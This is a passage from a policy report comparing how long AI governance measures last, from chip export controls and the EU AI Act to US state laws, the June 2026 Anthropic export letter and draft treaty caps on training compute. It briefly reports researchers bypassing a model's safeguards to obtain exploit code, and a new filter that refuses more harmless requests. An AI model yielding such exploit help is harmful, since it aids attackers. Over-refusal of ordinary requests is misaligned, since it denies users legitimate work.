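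The EU could ratify the treaty easily because its AI Act had entered into force a month before the treaty opened for signature. It declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the act. As with the American directive on autonomous weapons, the domestic rule came first and the international commitment was made to fit it. The EU can therefore change much of what it does under the treaty by amending the AI Act, and it has since amended the act.

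### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Much of the long order gave tasks to federal agencies. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies.

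President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so companies had no established reporting routine to defend, and probably few wanted one. Officials had less than 15 months to build habits around the order.

### Chip controls since October 2022

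The rules on exporting AI chips survived the same change of president. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The first version covered only chips that had both high processing power and fast data connections to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed models for China with slower connections. BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection speed criterion.

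The 2023 revision also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Quartz (2026) reported at the end of May that BIS had restated this rule in guidance, amid questions about whether Chinese firms had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip export licensing to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" let close allies buy freely, capped sales to most other countries, and for the first time put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

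The government has scrapped the rule's worldwide licence requirements and BIS does not enforce them, but they still appear in the regulations, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes.

The administration promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* considered, as one option, narrower controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling routes. BIS issued a similar interim rule 18 months later, on 16 November 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), it requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule aims to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power there over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026)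 adds that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes.

The rule followed a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

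Between those two dates BIS had loosened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia a letter that stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. By August it was licensing those sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that China could buy the much stronger H200, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put this into effect on 13 January. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips.

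*US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips entering the United States for testing would presumably owe a 25 percent tariff. The government would then earn money from a sale only if it granted the export license.

Congress may soon take part of this decision away from BIS. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that leaders of both houses have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. If the bill passes, a president will not be able to permit those sales with an announcement while the ban lasts.

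### Controls built against a rival

The chip rules exist to keep American technology ahead of China's, not to fulfill a promise to China. This affects how useful they would be under an agreement that China had joined.

An international AI agreement could reuse some of this system with little change. BIS has technical definitions of advanced chips, licensing officers who examine buyers, and a record of many large shipments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the rules, already allows controls that fulfil the country's declared international obligations, so the government could probably carry out the export side of an agreement without a new statute. Under the H200 rule, Chinese buyers also accept conditions on how they use the chips, which is closer to what an agreement would need than refusing licences outright.

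Export licensing officers mostly ask where a chip is going and who owns the buyer. To enforce a limit on training, they would need to know how many chips each data centre holds and what it uses them for. They would need the same information about American data centres, but Nvidia needs no export licence to sell chips to a data centre in Texas. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, so a system that checked only exports would miss the largest part of what China would want limited.

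Supporters of the controls might not support an agreement either. Many members of Congress back the controls because they want the United States to stay ahead, and a limit on both countries would work against that. Chip companies want to sell more chips. American chemical firms had a commercial reason to favour the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. Nvidia would have a similar reason only if joining an AI agreement opened a market that was otherwise closed, and each permission to sell to China makes that less likely.

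The reasons officials give for licensing decisions also show how far the goal can drift. BIS quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defending H200 sales on the ground that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That may be sensible trade policy, but an official enforcing a joint limit would need to be able to refuse a sale that was good for American industry.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a firmer legal basis than anything the United States has adopted nationally. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states, although each has to name authorities to enforce it. To amend it, the European Commission must propose a change, and the European Parliament and the member governments must agree to it.

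The act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover practices such as scoring people's social behaviour, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Companies that violate them risk fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

Since August 2025 the act has also regulated general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. As a last resort, it can order a model off the European market. Like the Council of Europe's treaty, the act exempts military and national security uses.

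The duties that affected the most companies were the first to be delayed. Makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, were supposed to meet detailed requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, which lawmakers agreed to in 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The same amendments added a ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

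Industry had lobbied hard for more time, but the Commission also had a practical argument for delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. These delays gave the law's opponents a respectable reason to postpone it. The bans needed much less preparation, and few large companies depended on the practices they prohibited.

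### California, New York and Washington

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down, and would have made the developers liable for some catastrophes. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who warn about such risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

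The largest developers had already published such plans, so SB 53 required little new of them and is shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure. But a company that drops its plan now has to answer to California's attorney general. The threshold could go out of date as developers learn to train strong models with less computing. A state department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them, whereas the European Commission can adjust its own threshold without a new act.

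New York has already weakened its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators promised to amend it, which they did in early 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's, although developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than the 15 days that California allows. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law.

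Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the defence act at the end of the year. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them.

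A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order but cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. There is no public sign that it had obtained either against California's SB 53 by early December 2026. Being state law therefore perhaps protects these statutes better than any clause in them does.

### Two institutes without a statute

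Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park. The institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and develop better tests.

The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million, and by 2025 it had a budget of roughly £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. No act of Parliament created it, and companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to put this arrangement into law, but has not yet done so. In February 2025 the government renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to threats such as cyberattacks,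 chemical and biological weapons and crime, excluding matters like bias.

The American institute started with much less. Congress gave it up to $10 million in 2024, and it probably has a few dozen staff. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its first director left soon after Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mission included defending American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

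CAISI nevertheless outlived the executive order issued around the time it was founded, and companies kept giving it models to test. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, and other leading developers agreed to join them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute cites this as proof that the government needs no new legal powers. Developers have their own reasons for taking part, such as getting advice from officials with access to secret intelligence. They might not hand over a model they expected to fail, and CAISI has no power to make them.

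Renaming the two institutes harmed them less than losing staff harmed the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. Governments that had rejected much of their predecessors' language on AI still found the institutes useful, because those governments also wanted to know what the new models could do. The institutes' survival is therefore only modest evidence of durability, since a minister who lost interest could close either one without a vote.

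### The June 2026 letter

In June 2026 the US government used the export rules against an American company's own models. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order described the framework as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a licensing requirement without a statute, and that courts would have stopped any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing.

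Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 was available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model.

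The letter covered only foreigners, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A company that could verify nationality could have kept serving American customers. The letter also did not stop Anthropic from training its next model.

Officials call this kind of document an "is informed" letter. It tells one company, privately and immediately, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS had been using such letters more often, including those it sent Nvidia in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter gave. The first is a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is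 a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Lawfare considered export law at least a plausible basis for the order. But BIS had apparently never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS had no such power. A rule aimed at a few countries' spies is also an odd basis for restricting every foreigner, including Canadians.

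Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the best argument for the government, which is that giving access to a model may amount to giving away its technology. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay finds this argument unconvincing because BIS doesn't apply the same logic to ordinary programs. Engineers can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the rules don't count showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS might have had a clearer route if it had listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from the diffusion rule the same administration had abandoned a year earlier.

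A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review, so the customer argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the act. Before any judge ruled on that question, the government began to ease the controls, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

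Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also reports that several weaker models, including one from China, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the controls kept very little from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

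Kessler defended the process to a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as Commerce. He said that these letters don't need the same review, and this one had not had it. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government's technical case for taking a product off the market thus rested on an institute with no statutory basis and no power to compel anyone.

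The letter also changed what "voluntary" meant, because companies now knew, Kessler told the committee, that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the June framework. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system without a law. The think tank worries mainly about favouritism, since a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's in secret. The framework was reportedly complete by early August, but the government had not published it, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covered.

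Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The June letter showed that the United States can take a frontier model out of use within a day, using a 2018 law and existing officials. But one department imposed the restriction without the usual review and lifted it 18 days later. Foreign governments could not rely on such a restraint in an international agreement, because an American official can end it so easily.

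### How long each instrument lasted

The table lists when each instrument began and when a government first weakened or undid it. Renaming an instrument is a much smaller change than revoking it, and some of those that have lasted are still new.

| Instrument | Legal form | Date made | Date weakened or undone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls on China | Regulation under a 2018 statute | 7 October 2022 | Eased for the H200, 13 January 2026; other rules tightened that November | 3 years 3 months |
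| Biden's AI order | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Nearly 15 months |
| British AI institute | Ministers' decision | November 2023 | Renamed, with a narrower mission, February 2025 | 15 months |
| American AI institute | Commerce Department decision | November 2023 | Renamed, with a new mission, June 2025 | 19 months |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force 1 August 2024 | Delay of high-risk duties proposed November 2025, agreed 2026 | Almost 16 months to the proposal |
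| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Opened 5 September 2024 | Not yet in force | None |
| Diffusion rule | Regulation under the 2018 statute | January 2025 | Abandoned 13 May 2025 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | 29 September 2025 | No known change by early December 2026 | 14 months so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | December 2025 | Softened early 2026, as agreed at signing | A few months |
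| Letter to Anthropic | Order to one company under export rules | 12 June 2026 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | 18 days |

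## Building an AI agreement into domestic institutions

No government has yet promised another to limit how powerful an AI model its companies may train. Researchers have drafted several agreements of this kind, and all of them depend on national laws and offices that mostly don't exist. The drafts cover chips and inspections in detail but leave much of the domestic implementation to each government.

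### What four drafts require at home

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each government would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared facility.

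Article IX of the draft obliges each member to create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers, punishes work on forbidden topics and receives reports of accidental discoveries. Members must also pass any statutes the penalties require. These duties concern only research. The draft also requires members to prohibit training above the cap, but it names no national office, penalty or budget for that. The research ban could also conflict with the US constitution's protection of free speech. In 1979 the US government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the higher courts could decide whether the law may treat privately developed knowledge as secret.

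*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty instead of a ban. Above a threshold of training compute, national AI safety institutes would examine each model during development, including its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing each one uses. To carry this out, a country would need a statute that gives its institute access to unreleased models and gives someone the power to order a pause. The British and American institutes can neither require this access nor order a pause, and in early 2025 China had no official institute.

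*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that relies on export licensing. Members would refuse to sell the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the standards of a new international AI agency. At home, each member would need rules for large training runs, a registry that tracks every advanced chip from factory to destruction, and licensing officers to block sales. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. The main gap is China, which Belfield expects the agency to leave out. Members would also find it hard to deny chips to the United States, which designs most of them.

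Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify whole countries. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the plan, a certified country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give legislatures a commercial reason to act, as the chemical weapons ban does. The plan would also require companies to hold a licence for training above a threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without one. However, a certifier who mostly checked statutes would have passed Russia on chemical weapons, so inspectors would need to look at whether the country had refused licences and stopped training runs.

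An exemption for the armed forces could undo any of these plans. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate those uses through unpublished documents. If a legislature put a training cap into such a law, the defence ministry could legally exceed the cap in secret. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have their treaty cover both military and civilian models.

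### Dario Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

A country can also legislate before any treaty exists. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined an American law that would apply to Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei runs, and its competitors. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

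Anthropic had published a fuller framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system of ratings and assignments meant to stop developers from picking lenient evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the federal law override state laws only on the safety matters the federal law covers.

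David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that the industry would control the rules meant to restrain it. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Dave Karpf had raised a worry similar to Sacks's about Amodei's previous essay, though from a position much friendlier to regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

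Anthropic does have an interest here. A leading company gains if compliance is expensive for newcomers, and it knows more about testing models than most of the officials who would write the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a rival framework from OpenAI describes the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on.

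But a commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad, as the chemical industry's support for the chemical weapons ban shows. Whether Amodei's plan amounts to regulatory capture depends on who sets the thresholds, who pays the evaluators, and whether officials could block an Anthropic model over the company's objections. Assigning evaluators to companies partly addresses this concern, and paying the evaluators from a public levy would address more of it.

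### A cap on training compute, built four ways

Suppose the American and Chinese presidents agree that nobody in either country may train a model using more than 10^25 operations. The United States could put this into effect in four ways, separately or together.

| Form | Who must act to undo it | Shortest time | How to evade it without repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential directive | The president | A day | Grant a secret exception; leave private companies outside it |
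| Regulation | The department that issued it, or Congress | Days, if the department claims a foreign affairs exemption; otherwise months | Announce that nobody will enforce it; redefine "training run" |
| Statute with a funded inspectorate | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses | Days in an emergency; usually months | Leave inspectors' posts empty; use a defence exemption |
| Licence conditions on data centres | The licensing office, or Congress for the law behind it | A day for a single licence | Waive a condition for one company; split a run among small sites |

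A presidential directive would be the quickest option to write but would cover the least. A president can order the Pentagon and the Energy Department's laboratories not to exceed the cap, but needs a statute to forbid a private company from training a model. President Biden likewise relied on a statute to require companies to report.

The regulation has a similar problem, because a company that trains its own model at home exports nothing. The Commerce Department could read the 2018 export act boldly, as it did with Anthropic, but a court might reject that reading. Officials can also drop a regulation without formally repealing it, as they did with the worldwide chip rule.

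Only the statute clearly covers private companies' AI training, and it would be the hardest to undo. Repealing it would normally require 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. But Congress can act quickly when its leaders agree. It authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a report that China had broken the cap might create the same urgency.

Neglect is a more likely danger than repeal. If a statute only ordered the government to "operate" an inspectorate, the government could leave it with nine people, like the Pentagon's civilian protection centre. Congress could set a minimum number of inspectors and give them their own budget line. As Scher and colleagues note, American meat plants may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Congress could similarly bar companies from starting a large training run without an inspector's written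 approval. Cutting the inspectorate would then stop lawful training instead of freeing companies from control, so developers would have their own reason to lobby for the inspectors' salaries. A president could still order the remaining inspectors to approve everything, so the law would need to make them publish or report each approval.

Each large data centre would need a licence to operate, renewable every year, with conditions that enforce the cap. Its operator would have to log all jobs and admit inspectors, who would check that the chip-hours not accounted for by logged work were too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also describe a limit on how chips are connected. An operator could wire chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside.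 These groups can efficiently run models that answer users' questions, but can't easily be combined to train a large model.

Slow wiring in data centres matters because once a legal cap is lifted, a developer could exceed it almost immediately. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in little more than a day, whereas Finland will have waited at least 21 months for its first new landmines. Rewiring a data centre would give the other side some warning, though nobody has tested how much. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading one run over many sites, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the more technical methods that Scher and Thiergart survey need years of development.

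### What could hold China to a cap

China has some of the same kinds of offices. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, and officials in its industry ministry receive the inspectors who verify the chemical weapons ban. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The regulator focuses mainly on political content and does not limit training compute, but it is a state office that already examines models. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law with a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found that five Chinese institutions, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, together do the work of a safety institute.

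None of these bodies can make the leadership keep a promise. The full session of the National People's Congress has never voted down a government bill. China's constitution had limited presidents to two terms since 1982, and changing it takes the votes of two-thirds of the deputies. In 2018 the Communist Party published its proposal to drop the limit, and two weeks later the deputies approved it by 2,958 votes to 2. Chinese law also bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, so a group like PAX could not sue over a broken cap. For China, the second column of the table would list the party leadership in every row, and the shortest time would always be a day.

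China could still keep its promise. It has publicly kept to its halt on nuclear testing since 1996 without courts or legislators to enforce it. Its leaders could also impose a cap faster than Congress could. In September 2025, for example, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Officials who spent years enforcing a cap would presumably build habits and careers around it, as Koh and the Chayeses would expect. But the Soviet Biopreparat program shows that a closed state can build an equally large bureaucracy to break a treaty.

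We can mostly only guess how any of this would work for AI, because the Chinese government publishes little about how it settles such questions. The United States would therefore have to rely more on inspectors, chip counts and wiring than on Chinese statutes. China has less need to guess about American law, because Congress debates a repeal in public. But after the letter to Anthropic, China would know how quickly one official can lift a restriction, so it too would probably insist on inspections.

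### Why a fixed number loosens

A cap limits the number of operations used in training because inspectors can count them, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap *t* years after signing would produce a model as capable as one that needed 3^*t* times as many operations on the day of signing.

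If efficiency tripled every year, 10^25 operations, the most the cap allows, could achieve after one year what took 3 × 10^25 at the start. The equivalent would be 27 times the cap after three years and 243 times after five. To hold ability steady, the governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^23 by the end of the third year. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the multiple after three years would be 216.

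Smaller sites become dangerous too. At the start, 100 H100s would need more than three years at full speed to reach the cap. Three years later, the same chips could train an equally able model in about 43 days. An inspectorate that began by watching a few dozen giant data centres would then need to watch university departments too. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms for this reason, but enforcing such restrictions is far harder than counting chips.

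Somebody must therefore have the power to change the cap. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that range from a yearly meeting to revision every couple of months. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the coalition's technical body can change the cap immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If either objects, the old cap returns and keeps loosening. The wider review conference meets only every three years, by which time a fixed cap would be 27 times looser.

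An international decision under an AI agreement would also not change American law by itself. Members of the ozone treaty regularly decide how much of certain chemicals each country may use, but in 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce these later decisions as law. For an AI agreement, Congress would have to authorise a domestic agency to adopt new limits by regulation. If every country had to amend a statute for each new limit, many would fall behind, as most members of the chemical weapons ban did when new nerve agents were added to it.

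This power could destroy the cap if officials could use it not only to lower the number as algorithms improve but also to raise it to please a president. Congress could let the inspectorate lower the cap on its own but require a vote to raise it, a safeguard missing from its law on Army interrogation methods. The two governments could also agree in advance that the cap falls to a third of its previous level every year unless both decide otherwise, so that a deadlock would not loosen it.

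### The case against permanence

A cap that only ever tightens would eventually do harm if AI became safe to develop, and political entrenchment would protect the cap even then. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will want to know how restrictions end before they accept them. Finke calls an agreed test for raising the cap a "relaxation condition". Ideally, the test would track the real danger, even though companies would try to satisfy it on paper and others might try to keep the cap after it had served its purpose. Those others could easily include inspectors whose jobs depended on the cap.

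Finke surveyed eight agreements and found that none sets out the conditions under which the whole treaty has achieved its purpose and should end. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied member withdraws.

| Agreement | Intended duration | Notice to leave | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least to the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made unlimited | 3 months | North Korea |
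| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Ozone convention (1985) and its protocol | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | United States, twice |
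| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months, not during a war | Nobody |

(Finke lists a six-month notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's text requires three.) The table does not show that long notice periods keep countries from leaving, since the biological weapons ban has one of the shortest and no country has left it. Russia stayed in that treaty while violating it, which is presumably easier without inspections.

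For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a member could leave with four months' notice.

The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The reasoning is sensible if members can't see the project coming or stop it. Good chip tracking would give them more warning, and if no outsider were close, Finke would drop the right to leave altogether.

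Scher and colleagues want withdrawal to take 12 months, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. They admit this goes beyond earlier withdrawal clauses. The two countries that matter most also seem unlikely to comply, because a government that leaves to build stronger AI will not hand over its chips first. The proposal keeps the option of sabotage or military strikes against a country that goes ahead with stronger AI, but that threat is not very credible between nuclear powers.

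The longer notice period also gives a new American president more chance to reverse a predecessor's withdrawal. A president can withdraw alone, and a successor can cancel the notice only while it is still running. Four months' notice would let the successor cancel only a withdrawal announced in the last four months of a four-year term, while 12 months' notice would extend that to the whole last year. The Open Skies exit took effect two months before a new president arrived, so a notice period a few months longer would have let him cancel it. But a government that feared being trapped might refuse to join, or might break the cap in secret rather than wait. Finke ranks the freedom to leave above ease of verification for that reason.

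### Sunset, review or certification

Under a sunset clause, supporters of the cap would have to win a new vote every few years, and opponents could end it by blocking one, which 41 of the 100 US senators can usually do. Another weakness, according to Finke, is that companies expecting the cap to expire would prepare by gathering chips and planning larger runs. Finke's own five-year term has this problem, since one major power could end the agreement by refusing to extend it, without having to cite an extraordinary event. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows how fragile a fixed term can be. The two governments extended it in 2021 only days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty ran out in February 2026.

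Expiry dates are more useful for permissions than for limits. If a data centre's licence ends every year, training has to stop unless officials renew it. The Dutch licence for F-35 parts went wrong because it never expired. Putting a five-year expiry date on the AI cap itself could go wrong, because the cap would lapse if officials did nothing.

Scheduled reviews are safer than a sunset clause because they leave the rule in force while people argue. Delegates can meet and decide nothing, though, so a review can do more if they must vote on a specific proposal to raise, lower or keep the cap, and publish their reasons. Reviews should happen at least once a year because algorithms improve so quickly.

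Experts could advise on that vote. A yearly report like the certification of American nuclear weapons could make it awkward to raise the cap too early. But nuclear scientists know what a working warhead looks like, whereas the British AI institute has said that its tests can't yet certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Finke describes one trial in which no tester defeated a model's safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

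Finke also considers keeping the cap until AI stops causing harm. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious people. This condition would be easy to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents, and a year with few incidents from weak models would prove little about stronger ones.

Experts are thus better placed to report a danger than to declare it over. This is a reason to require the agreement of both governments, as well as the experts' approval, to raise the cap. But either government, or a cautious panel, could then keep the limit in place after it had stopped being useful. A member that lost patience could still give notice and leave, and a long notice period would give the others time to offer a higher cap before it left.
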